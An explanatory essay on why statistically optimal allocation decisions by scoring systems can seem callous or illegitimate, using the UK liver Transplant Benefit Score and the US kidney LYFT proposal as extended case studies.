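# When statistically optimal choices by machines are perceived as callous or illegitimate

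## What it means for a choice to be statistically best, and what people object to

Hospitals, transplant services, insurers and government agencies often have to decide who gets something that not everyone can have, such as a liver, an intensive-care bed or payment for a treatment. Many now base the decision partly on a score that a statistical model computes for each person. In a 2024 survey, 71% of American acute-care hospitals reported using predictive models inside their electronic patient records. Some of these scores improve results on average but still make people angry. Those affected may see the decision as cold, unfair or made by something that had no right to make it.

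A choice is usually called statistically best because it maximises the expected outcome, which is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, an operation that gives a patient a 50% chance of ten more years and a 50% chance of none has an expected outcome of five years, so by this rule it is better than a drug that gives four years for certain. Each patient who has the operation gets either ten years or none, and five is the average over many such patients. Much of the dispute is about whether an average is the right basis for a decision about one person.

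### Triage and risk scores

Triage is sorting patients by priority when a service cannot treat everyone at once, or at all. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, credits the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey with its most lasting rule, that surgeons should begin with the most dangerously wounded, whatever their rank. The rule dates from the wars of the 1790s and after. Armies had always sorted their wounded, but Larrey added the requirement to disregard rank. Basu also points out that a service with limited capacity cannot avoid sorting, because without a rule it serves whoever arrived first or shouted loudest.

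Larrey's rule ranks people by urgency, meaning how likely they are to die soon without the treatment. Larrey had to judge that by eye. Many American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that a nurse applies on arrival. Basu reports a 2023 audit of 5.3 million visits in which the assigned level was wrong 32.2% of the time. Most of those errors rated the patient's case as more urgent than it turned out to be. In 3.3% of visits, about 176,000, the case was rated as less urgent than it was, and this happened about 19% more often for Black patients than for white ones. Anyone who objects to software in this role has to compare it with the record of the people and scales it would replace.

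A risk score is a number computed from a person's data, such as age, diagnoses and blood results, that estimates the chance of an event such as death. To be useful, it has to rank people roughly in order of risk. For many decisions it also has to be calibrated, meaning that predicted rates match actual rates, so that about 20% of the people given a 20% risk have the event. If a calibrated score were doubled for everyone, the ranking would stay the same, but the predicted risks would be twice the actual rates.

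Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, call this property the Achilles heel of predictive analytics. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, explains that this is because researchers often neglect calibration when they build and test a model. Studies of machine-learning models leave it out more often than any other usual measure of performance.

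### Why institutions use statistical prediction

The case for statistical prediction predates computers. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored men who came before the Illinois parole board by giving them one point for each of 21 factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points went on to commit another crime, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes this as the earliest of the studies that the American psychologist Paul Meehl gathered in his 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked only whether a trained professional or a formula predicts better when both have the same data about the same people and a short list of possible outcomes. The formula was seldom worse and often much better.

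Later comparisons have mostly had similar results. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Recht's summary of its 136 comparisons, the formula was clearly more accurate than the professional in 46%, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%. Some recent studies, though not all, have found the same pattern. In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), a study of very small newborns, a model scored 79 out of 100 and the clinicians a median of 52.

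*Prognostic predictions in psychosis* (2025) found that psychiatrists and a model were about equally poor at predicting whether patients' symptoms would remit. Both were scored by AUC, which here is the chance that a forecaster ranks a random patient whose symptoms remit as more likely to remit than a random patient whose symptoms do not. The psychiatrists scored 0.58 and the model 0.59, where random guessing would score 0.5.

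Recht thinks Meehl's result is close to inevitable, because of what "better" means in these contests. It means better on average. Take 100 patients who look identical in the data, 20 of whom will die. Score each forecast by the squared gap between the predicted probability of death, *p*, and what happened (1 for death, 0 for survival). If *q* is the death rate in the group, the average penalty is

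*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* = *q*. Forecasting 20% for all 100 patients costs 0.16 on average, while forecasting survival for all of them costs 0.20. Nobody who has to work from those data alone, and so has to give the 100 patients the same forecast, can do better than 0.16. The best forecast is therefore a count of similar past cases, so long as the future resembles the past. Recht's name for this is "metrical determinism": whoever fixes the yardstick has already fixed the best action.

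A professional may know something that is not in the data. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. He granted that a person might notice the broken leg even though it was not in the table. He proposed recording each time professionals overrode the table and counting how often they were right. This seems hard to fault as an answer about accuracy.

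Some people object to judging an individual by group statistics at all. The psychologist Gordon Allport wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person either will or will not. Hardly anyone who works with probabilities would now accept this as an argument against using them, but it holds up better as a description of how it feels to be scored.

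Recht accepts Meehl's finding but does not want statistical formulas to make the final decision. Populations change faster than people update the formulas, so scores become outdated, and some medical scores stay in use for decades. Doctors and judges also weigh benefits that are missing from the data. Many people also resist formulas because of what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement even when an algorithm does as well or better.

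### One treatment slot and three patients

Even a perfect prediction does not determine whom to treat. Suppose a hospital can treat only one of three patients, and everyone agrees on the following figures.

| Patient | Survives the year untreated | Survives the year treated | Further years if alive | Added survival | Expected life-years gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 70% | 8 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
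| B | 60% | 90% | 45 | 0.30 | 13.5 |
| C | 5% | 25% | 15 | 0.20 | 3.0 |

The fifth column is survival benefit, which is expected survival with the treatment minus expected survival without it. The last column multiplies that benefit by the years of life each patient can expect. Its unit is the life-year, one year of life for one person.

A hospital that ranks patients by urgency treats C, who has a 95% chance of dying within the year. If it ranks them by added survival, it treats A, because the slot raises A's chance of survival by 50 percentage points and nobody else's by more than 30. If it ranks them by life-years gained, it treats B, who is the least likely of the three to die without treatment but would lose decades of life by dying.

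If the same three patients arrived 100 times, always treating A would leave about 135 people alive at the end of the year, always treating B about 115, and always treating C about 105. But always treating B would yield about 4,285 life-years in total, compared with 3,335 for A. Choosing between A and B therefore means choosing between 20 more survivors and 950 more years of life, and no further data about the patients would show which is worth more.

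More detailed units require more judgements of the same kind. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which counts a year in poor health as less than one, so somebody first has to decide how much a year with a given illness is worth. If B's health would be so poor that each future year counted for less than about 0.3, while A's counted in full, A's total would exceed B's.

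A system's aim, which engineers call its objective function, is the quantity it is built to maximise or rank by. A choice is "optimal" only relative to an aim that someone has chosen. A hospital that tells C's family that its system made the optimal choice has therefore told them very little. The family could accept every figure in the table and still object to the result. They might even reject all attempts to add up benefits across different people, as some philosophers do.

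The aim also determines how good the prediction has to be. A faulty score might report every survival chance as its square, so that 70% comes out as 49% and 20% as 4%. The patients would stay in the same order, so a hospital that ranks by urgency would still correctly treat C. But A's added survival would fall to 45 points and B's would rise to 45, turning A's clear lead into a tie. Unlike ranking by urgency, ranking by benefit depends on the differences between probabilities, so it needs them to be calibrated.

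### Callousness and the right to decide

People who object to a machine's statistically best choice may call it callous or illegitimate, and these are separate charges. Calling it callous criticises the decider's character, for not caring or for caring about the wrong things, whereas calling it illegitimate means the decider had no right to decide, however kindly it acted. A court can have full authority to pass a heartless sentence, while a neighbour who takes over a family's medical decisions out of affection has no authority to make them.

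It is odd to call a formula callous, since it has no feelings, and the charge may really belong to the people who built or bought it. Still, the popular picture is of a cold-hearted machine. In the 2004 film *I, Robot*, a robot reaches two sinking cars and rescues the detective Del Spooner, who has a 45% chance of survival by IMDb's account of the scene, and leaves a girl with an 11% chance. Spooner had begged it to save the girl, and he later complains, as TV Tropes summarises the scene, that a human would have put a child's life before an adult's. He is not objecting to the percentages, and counting life-years would not answer his complaint either, since the girl would need about four times as many years ahead of her as Spooner for that count to favour her.

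Real people voice related worries about more mundane decisions. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of automated decisions. Their concerns included arbitrariness, indignity and generalisation. The concern about generalisation is close to Allport's complaint that the decision rests on what other people did.

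A decision-maker has perceived legitimacy when the people affected believe it has the right to decide and decides acceptably. It has normative legitimacy if it actually has that right, whatever people believe. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that writers on automated decisions repeatedly confuse the two (they call perceived legitimacy "descriptive"). Belief can be mistaken, as when the public thought well of Enron until its misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect more such mistakes with automated systems because people stop questioning things they live with every day, software seems objective, and firms often keep the workings secret. Perceived legitimacy still matters in practice, since a system the public won't tolerate may not last.

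Stone and Mittelstadt also deny that good results confer a right to decide. Even if you are a careful investor with a fine record and would manage a friend's money much better than the friend does, you have no right to take it over. Some theorists disagree and hold that power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends at least as well as any feasible alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt can concede part of this. They say apartheid South Africa was right to enforce its law against murder, even though the regime was illegitimate. A good enough outcome may justify letting a decision stand without settling who was entitled to make it. For a scoring system that saves lives, this position seems more realistic than either full approval or abolition.

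### The four objections

People make four kinds of complaint about statistically best choices, and each needs a different answer. Three of the examples below come from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures.

- The objection to the prediction is that the number is wrong. Epic, a large American health-software company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model for predicting sepsis, and a 2021 study measured 0.63.
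- The objection to the aim is that the system ranks people by the wrong quantity. ImpactPro, a product of the company Optum that hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, predicted what patients would cost, which is a poor guide to what they need when some of them have trouble getting care at all.
- The objection to the decider is that the wrong party decides. Stone and Mittelstadt's example is COMPAS, a risk score through which the private company Northpointe gained influence over whether American courts detain people before trial.
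- The objection to the procedure is that the way of deciding is unfair. A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, in many cases on incorrect data, and the parents had no means of redress.

Stone and Mittelstadt use three questions from the philosopher Seth Lazar: who exercises power, how, and for what ends. These match the objections to the decider, the procedure and the aim. They include accuracy in "how", but there is good reason to treat it separately, because it can be checked against outcomes. Anyone with the records can check whether patients given a 20% risk of death died at that rate, but no records can show that saving life-years is a better aim than saving lives.

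The two groups also disagree about what follows from a bad score. Wang and colleagues would presume any system of this type illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids seven common flaws, including inaccuracy and the lack of any way to contest a decision. Stone and Mittelstadt think this emphasis is misplaced, because a developer could fix every flaw on such a list and still have no right to decide. They acknowledge, however, that Wang and colleagues call accuracy and fairness necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy.

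Some cases, such as ImpactPro, fit under more than one heading. If Optum's aim was to find the patients with the greatest need, then cost was a bad measure of need, and the fault lay in the prediction. For a hospital that mainly wanted to hold down its spending, the model would have predicted the right thing, and patients would have had to object to the aim. Which complaint applies depends on what the institution was trying to achieve, and patients often can't find that out.

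## The British liver transplant score and the complaint of younger patients

Since 20 March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has used a score to rank most adults waiting for a liver. It has published the score's aim, the simulations behind it and regular reports on the results, so outsiders can check far more about it than about most medical scores. Deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years. But the gap between younger and older patients' waiting times widened, and in 2025 an official review recommended redesigning the scheme.

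There are not enough donor livers for everyone on the waiting list. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 815 people were on the list on 1 April 2023 and another 1,148 joined over the next twelve months. Of these 1,963 people, 884 (45%) received a transplant in that time.

### How the score works

Before 2018 a liver went first to the transplant centre whose zone included the donor's hospital, and the doctors there chose the patient, usually the sickest. In November 2013 the transplant service set up a working group to compare alternatives against two goals that can conflict. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient registers.

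The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three aims that the service considered. A scheme based on need gives the liver to the most urgent patient first. Most countries do this and it is easy to understand, but the sickest patients may not live long after the operation. A scheme based on utility gives the liver to whoever will live longest with it, so more of the sickest patients die waiting. Survival benefit is a compromise that favours people who would die soon without a transplant and do well with one. The Trust also calls it the hardest of the three to measure. The working group recommended survival benefit in November 2014.

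The score comes from two statistical models, known as M1 and M2. M1 estimates a patient's survival on the waiting list without a transplant, and M2 estimates the same patient's survival with the particular liver on offer. Both look five years ahead. The Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is the difference:

TBS = M2 − M1

Each term is the expected number of days alive within the next five years, so neither can exceed 1,826. If half of a group of similar patients would die after exactly one year and the rest would live beyond five, each patient's figure is 0.5 × 365 + 0.5 × 1,826, or about 1,095 days.

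NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a paper on methods, explains how statisticians built the models from British records. They fitted the original M1 to 4,827 registrations and M2 to 3,484 transplants, all from 2006 to 2012, and treated patients with liver cancer separately. M1 starts from a baseline curve, which gives a reference patient's chance of still being alive on each day. For patients without cancer, the reference was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease and specified blood results. The model then adjusts for how a given patient differs from him. If *S*₀(*t*) is the reference patient's chance of surviving to day *t*, and another patient's risk of death is *r* times as high, that patient's chance is

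*S*(*t*) = *S*₀(*t*)^*r*

If 80% of reference patients survive a year, a patient with double the hazard of death has a 64% (0.8²) chance of surviving that long. An error in the baseline curve affects every prediction based on it.

The waiting-list records are also biased. Patients leave them on the day of their transplant, and in those years doctors chose patients mostly because they were very ill. Dropping these patients would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who were still waiting, but the correction produced wide margins of error.

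The first version of the score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. The current policy lists 16 and six. The facts about the patient include age, type of disease, year of registration, kidney support, fluid in the abdomen and several blood results, and for cancer patients also the number and size of tumours. Those about the donor include age, cause of death and diabetes. Because M2 depends on the donor, the computer recalculates every patient's score for every liver.

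The score applies only to some livers and some patients. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, about half of all livers, go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. A liver from a brain-dead donor goes first to anyone who will die soon without one, then to a few other priority groups, such as children with a rare liver cancer and people who need two organs. If nobody in those groups takes it, a random draw sends it to one of two lists. Nine times in ten it goes to patients with chronic liver disease or the main type of liver cancer, whom the service ranks by score after checking blood group and body weight. Otherwise it goes to patients with "variant syndromes", such as intractable itching, whom the service ranks by waiting time.

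The service then offers the liver to the top patient by name, and the patient's surgeons have 45 minutes to accept or decline. They often decline. In NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, which covers the period to September 2025, 4,419 livers went to the scored list, and surgeons transplanted 2,389 of them into the named patients. One patient received 34 offers. The score therefore sets the order of offers, but a surgeon still decides whether each liver suits the patient.

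### What a five-year limit leaves out

Suppose a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old need the same liver, and that everyone knows exactly how long each would live.

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Years lived without the transplant | 2 | 1 |
| Years lived with the transplant | 30 | 12 |
| Years gained | 28 | 11 |
| Years counted with the transplant, up to five | 5 | 5 |
| Score in years | 3 | 4 |

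The 65-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain 17 more years from it than the 65-year-old would. The score was meant to combine urgency with survival after the transplant, but both patients reach its maximum for survival, so it ranks them only by how soon they would die without the liver.

A somewhat longer limit would not help the 30-year-old. With a ten-year limit, that patient would score eight and the older patient nine, and their scores would not be equal until the limit reached 13 years. Removing the limit would cause a different problem, because a 30-year-old who could safely wait ten years but would gain 20 years from the transplant would outrank a 65-year-old with one year left and 11 to gain.

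Attia, Webb and colleagues found much the same pattern in the actual score in 2024, in a modelling study that seven patient charities later quoted in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They took the ages and blood results of 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, filled in the other factors with synthetic data, and calculated what the score would predict. These are the medians:

| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
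| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by UKELD, a British measure of severity based on blood tests, and by two foreign measures, but the older group's transplant score was nearly twice as high. Almost all of the gap comes from M1, the prediction of life without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups. The predictions of life after a transplant differ by 26 days. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to become severely ill before they scored that high. The scores used in America and by Eurotransplant, which shares organs among several European countries,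 did not favour either age group.

Younger patients can base two complaints on this table. One is that M1 exaggerates the danger to older patients or understates the danger to younger ones, which is an objection to the prediction. The other is that the score ignores everything after the fifth year. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a short public statement, lists more life-years from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list as the expected results. A five-year count is a faulty measure of life-years. The charities attribute the limit to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began, which suggests that nobody chose it on principle. However, more data now exist and the limit has stayed, so it is fair to treat five-year survival as the scheme's real aim and the complaint as an objection to that aim.

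### Whether the scheme saved lives

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, built M1 and M2 from one set of patients and tested them on another. They simulated ranking patients by M1 alone, by M2 alone and by the difference between the two, compared deaths on the waiting list and years of life, and judged the difference best. During the first two years of the scheme, the service used the score to offer 68% of livers from brain-dead donors. Waiting-list mortality was significantly lower than before the scheme (p < 0.0001), and survival from the day of listing was significantly better (p = 0.005). Survival after the transplant did not get worse.

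Attia and colleagues criticise the score but agree that short-term deaths on the list fell. They also say the scheme moved livers from younger to older patients and evened out mortality across the age range. That is an argument for the scheme, since older patients had been more likely to die waiting. The service's records for 2018–19, the scheme's first full financial year, suggest that they were still at greater risk. Of 394 people aged 60 or over on the list, 28 (7%) died or became too ill for surgery, compared with 12 of 376 (3%) aged 17 to 49. The older group had the higher rate even though 54% of them had received a transplant, compared with 41% of the younger group.

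The longer record is weaker evidence for the scheme. Before it began, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of that period, and the mix of patients and donors has changed. A before-and-after comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the score, because the service began sharing these livers nationally on the same day. Some of the lives saved may be due to national sharing, which allows a liver from Newcastle to go to the patient who most needs it in London.

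### Cancer patients and the missing years

NHS Blood and Transplant's own investigation found a serious fault in the score's predictions. Its results paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), reports simulations of the 2018–19 allocation under 14 versions of the score. Cancer patients made up 21% of the list but came top for only 5% of livers under the version then in use.

The cause was mostly technical. Predicted survival on the list depended on which past year the model used as its reference, and new cancer patients were being scored as if they had registered in 2009. Changing only the reference year for cancer patients, to 2011, raised the number of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first from 26 to 104. A fault like this can lower a whole group's ranking against everyone else without changing the order of urgency within the group. A patient's place in the queue could therefore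 depend on a choice of reference year that few doctors or patients would have known about.

This was due to a shortage of data. Most people have received a transplant, died or left the list within two years, so M1 is based on little data for years three to five. This matters most for younger patients. The 861 days that Attia and colleagues report for them must come partly from those later years, since two years contain only about 730 days, while the 263 days for older patients could come almost entirely from the first two years. Younger patients' low scores therefore depend partly on the years with the least evidence. The statisticians eventually replaced the baseline curves with new ones built from published studies of comparable patients.

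Choosing a replacement for the old version forced the working group to say what it wanted. Here are the actual results and four of the simulations:

| | Died or became too ill | Livers for which a cancer patient came top | Estimated patient-years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What actually happened | 61 | 12% (of transplants) | – |
| Score as then in use | 49 | 5% | 4,086 |
| Version with the most patient-years | 51 | 3% | 4,131 |
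| Version with the fewest deaths | 42 | 23% | 3,725 |
| Version recommended | 48 | 15% | 3,886 |

The group rejected the version with the most patient-years because it gave cancer patients too little priority for their share of the list, and the version with the fewest deaths because it gave them too much. The version it recommended had about 5% fewer patient-years than the score then in use, and one fewer death. The differences in deaths are small enough to be due to chance, and the patient-years are a model's estimates. Even so, the people in charge of a scheme designed to maximise survival also required that a large group of patients get roughly its share, rather than simply taking the version that scored best.

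That repair made things worse for younger patients. People aged 17 to 49 were 31% of the list and received 28% of the transplants in 2018–19, but would have received 24% under the recommended version. The paper acknowledges this and explains that cancer patients tend to be older, so the livers they receive are disproportionately ones that would otherwise have gone to younger patients. The service updated the score on 4 October 2022. In May 2023 it also stopped counting whether patients without cancer were in hospital, which was statistically significant in the new models.

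By then the argument had reached *The Lancet*, where Attia, Stutchfield and colleagues published a letter in March 2023 titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. The title also calls for transparency, so it objects to both the prediction and the procedure. They returned to the subject in July. In 2025 the charities were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

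### What patients objected to

In 2023, newspapers reported on the age gap in waiting times. According to the summary on agediscrimination.info, before the scheme, when doctors chose the recipients, people aged 26 to 39 waited about 172 days on average, some 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since nearly quadrupled to 156 days. The service replied that it has to make hard choices to save as many lives as possible, and 69 people had died waiting in the previous year.

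This answers a complaint that the scheme is heartless, but it does not deal with the five-year limit. The service has claimed to save both the most lives and the most life-years. The limit mostly hides the difference between these aims, because nearly everyone who gets a liver does well for five years. Younger patients still have no explanation of why another 25 years of life would not count.

In their joint statement of April 2025, the charities also complained about the quality of life on the list. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after more than three years, had become too ill to do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who was 27 at transplant, had secretly planned suicide after a couple of years of waiting. PSC Support, which published the statement, represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts usually diagnosed in people's twenties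 or thirties. These patients do well by a count of deaths. In 2018–19, one of the 111 on the list died or became too ill, compared with 61 of all 1,194 patients. They also received 10% of the transplants while making up 9% of the list. Neither figure measures the years of illness they are complaining about.

The formula does worse than leave out quality of life. It subtracts M1, so each extra day that a patient is expected to survive on the list lowers the score by one, however bad that day is. If a day on the list counted as half a day, as it might in a QALY calculation, the older group's advantage would shrink from 624 days to 325, using the medians from Attia and colleagues. Somebody would then have to defend the figure of one half, and the charities concede that comparing quality of life across different liver diseases is difficult. They object to the aim, so better survival data would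 not resolve their objection. Their complaint also extends beyond the score. One of the four patients they quote, who had unbearable itching, was on the variant list, where waiting time alone sets the order.

On procedure, the charities wanted experts to review the calculation and the service to explain it in a form patients could follow, because the weight of each factor was unclear. The service had disclosed the weights in committee papers, and Allen and colleagues described the scheme in a medical journal in 2024, six years after it began. But a table of hazard ratios does little to help patients understand why they have not been offered a liver, and patients had no way to appeal against their priority. In September 2019 the service also accidentally introduced an untested software change to the liver scheme while updating the kidney and pancreas schemes. For eight days, the change altered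 how many patients appeared as named candidates.

Few of these critics say that a computer should have no part in choosing who gets a liver. The closest to that objection is PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft report of the official review. It asks the service to keep letting centres choose who gets the livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because doctors there have used that freedom to help PSC patients whom the score ranks low. Those doctors can notice and act on facts that the score leaves out, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example. But a patient's chances then depend partly on which centre they attend, which is the kind of inequality the scheme was supposed to reduce.

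### The 2025 review

The service began asking patients for their views in March 2025, with help from the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025). By September a draft report was circulating. As PSC Support describes it, the draft recommended:

- a score based on need, with quality of life and other clinical factors added to the blood tests
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- one system for chronic disease, cancer and variant syndromes, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses
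- an appeals process, and a tool with which people could calculate their priority

PSC Support endorsed most of this but was alarmed that changes to the existing scheme, agreed more than five years earlier, had still not been made.

The first recommendation would give up survival benefit, the idea the service built the scheme on. In practice the change may be smaller than it sounds, because a five-year limit already makes the score work much like a ranking by urgency. The treatment of age would matter more, because most of the gap that Attia and colleagues measured would disappear if patients with the same UKELD score had the same priority.

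This would satisfy younger patients who want equal treatment when they are equally ill. It would not help those who complain that the score leaves out their later years, because a score based on need does not count years gained. In April the charities asked for greater emphasis on life-years beyond the fifth and a review of the weight given to age. The draft, as PSC Support reports it, meets only the second request. There is a reasonable case for stopping there, because counting all later years would move livers away from older patients, who already die more often on the list, and would rely on predictions decades ahead from a service that has struggled to predict the third year.

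In November 2025 the service's statisticians were working out what effect the recommendations would have, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist, sat on the working group that revised the score in 2021 and later co-wrote the *Lancet* letter against it. In July 2026 Mehew and colleagues, two of whom work for the transplant service, still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. A separate study of whether age, sex, ethnicity and poverty affect access to a liver received ethical approval in September 2024, and the Health Research Authority's *Equity of access to liver transplantation in the UK* lists it as lasting three years.

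## American kidneys and lungs: a life-years formula dropped, and public values built into a score

The British liver score doesn't count survival beyond five years. American officials proposed a kidney formula with no such limit but dropped it after patients and doctors objected, partly because it would have moved transplants from older people to younger ones. They later built a points system for lungs and asked hundreds of people how much each factor should matter. Comparing the two cases gives a rough test of whether consultation changes what a scoring system does or only how people feel about it.

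About 100,000 people are on the American transplant list, and most need a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the government chartered to distribute organs from dead donors, used to rank adults for kidneys mainly by how long they had waited. Many people consider that rule fair, but it ignores how long a kidney or its recipient is likely to last. Some kidneys that could have worked for decades went to patients with only a few years to live, while younger patients outlived the poor kidneys they received and had to rejoin the list. In 2004 the network's board told its kidney committee to consider ranking patients by how much they would benefit from a transplant.

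### Life Years From Transplant

The committee's main idea was Life Years From Transplant, or LYFT. *Calculating Life Years from Transplant (LYFT)* (Wolfe, McCullough and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a patient's expected median lifespan with a particular kidney minus the expected median lifespan on dialysis. The median is the time by which half of a group of similar patients would have died. Scores were similar across sexes, racial groups and types of insurance, but younger patients tended to score higher.

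OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), which invited comments on the idea, counts each year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year, because patients report a lower quality of life on dialysis than with a working transplant. If *G* is the number of years with a working transplant, *F* the years on dialysis after it fails, and *W* the years the patient would live on dialysis without one, then

LYFT = *G* + 0.8*F* − 0.8*W*

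The document gives the example of a 55-year-old with diabetes who would live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 on dialysis, a gain of 3.6 years before any discount. If the kidney worked the whole time, the discount would raise the score to 4.4, because the formula would count the 4.0 years on dialysis as only 3.2. The British liver score has no such discount.

The committee also tested limits of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 years. Short limits favoured patients who would do badly on dialysis, while long ones favoured patients who would live longer after a transplant. The committee decided against any limit because kidney recipients live relatively long.

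In 2007 the committee asked for views on ranking patients for most kidneys by LYFT alone. Of all the systems it simulated for the 2008 document, this produced the most life-years, but it also sharply reduced transplants for older patients. Patients wanted their priority to rise the longer they waited. Some people warned that those with low scores would lose hope and might even stop dialysis. So in 2008 the committee proposed a blend:

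Score = 0.8 × LYFT × (1 − *D*) + *T* × (0.2 + 0.8*D*)

Here *T* is years on dialysis and *D* is the quality of the kidney, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Patients whose immune systems would reject many donors' kidneys got up to four extra points.

Suppose a 30-year-old would gain 12 years and has been on dialysis for one, while a 60-year-old would gain three years and has been on dialysis for six. For the best kidney, the younger patient scores 9.8 and the older one 3.6. For the worst, where only dialysis time counts, they score 1 and 6. The older patient scores higher once *D* passes about 0.55. The committee kept some weight on dialysis time even for the best kidneys, so that young patients still had a reason to look for a living donor. After an earlier policy gave children priority for kidneys from young donors, fewer children received one from a living donor.

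In simulations, the blend added 10,268 years of life after transplant each year, but only 3,402 after subtracting the years recipients would have lived on dialysis. Much of the difference arises because patients who live long with a transplant also tend to live longer without one. Black patients' share of transplants rose from 32.5% to 37.7%, while the share going to people aged 50 or over fell from 50% to 38%.

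### Age and the law

The public strongly opposed LYFT at a forum in St Louis in January 2009. Transplant centres also had a practical objection. As OPTN's *Proposal to Substantially Revise The National Kidney Allocation System* (2012) explains, a patient's priority could change greatly from one kidney to the next, so centres could not tell whose medical tests to keep up to date. Many people also thought the formula had too many variables. A simpler formula could meet these procedural objections, but the objection about age was harder to answer because it concerned the formula's aim.

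In 2011 the committee suggested a simpler plan, described in OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*. It would offer 80% of kidneys first to patients within 15 years of the donor's age and allocate the other 20% by expected survival. Many experts considered age matching fairer than ignoring age, according to KFF Health News. But that August the committee learned that the plan might break the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, because it used age as an arbitrary dividing line. The committee's chair, John Friedewald, told KFF Health News that the Department of Justice had raised the objection and that the committee dropped the plan as a result.

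The committee could still use age to predict survival. *Kidney Allocation and the Limits of the Age Discrimination Act* (Eidelson, 2013) explains that a federally funded programme may use age to approximate something it needs to know but cannot practically measure. A health department official advised the committee that age was a suitable stand-in for conditions such as heart disease, which were missing from the network's data.

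The law was less clear on whether the network needs to estimate survival at all. When the department issued its rules in 1979, it concluded that the Act does not, for example, permit a medical school to reject applicants aged 35 and over because they would practise for fewer years. Eidelson thinks the transplant network has a better case, because its regulations tell it to seek "the best use of donated organs".

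Eidelson also argues that this legal test misses part of what people object to. The test is whether age is a good enough measure of something useful. Older patients could accept that it is and still take the policy as a public statement that their lives are worth less. Eidelson worries that the legal argument will cut short the moral one, as seems to have happened with age matching.

### What the 2014 system gave up

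The system that took effect in 2014 uses expected survival in allocating only a fifth of kidneys. A formula ranks adults by estimated survival after a transplant, using their age, years on dialysis, diabetes and any earlier transplant. The fifth of adults with the longest expected survival get priority for the best fifth of kidneys, after a few other groups, such as children and people who have donated an organ. For other kidneys, priority still depends largely on waiting time, which now includes any time on dialysis before joining the list. Counting that time was meant to help patients from ethnic minorities, who often join late.

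Some of the new rules had little to do with life-years. Patients earn one point for each year of waiting, but those whose immune systems would reject a kidney from almost any donor get 202 points. In 2010 such patients had received 0.09 compatible offers a year, compared with about 17 for patients without this problem.

Age remains the main influence on who gets the best kidneys. *Proposal to Substantially Revise the National Kidney Allocation System* (Friedewald, 2013), a presentation to the board, shows that the top fifth of candidates would have included 97% of listed adults aged 25 or under, 44% of those aged 36 to 45, 10% of those aged 46 to 55 and nobody older. Health also matters, so a 25-year-old with diabetes ranks below a healthy 40-year-old. The committee had stopped using age as an explicit category, but the ranking had the same effect as an age limit for anyone over 55.

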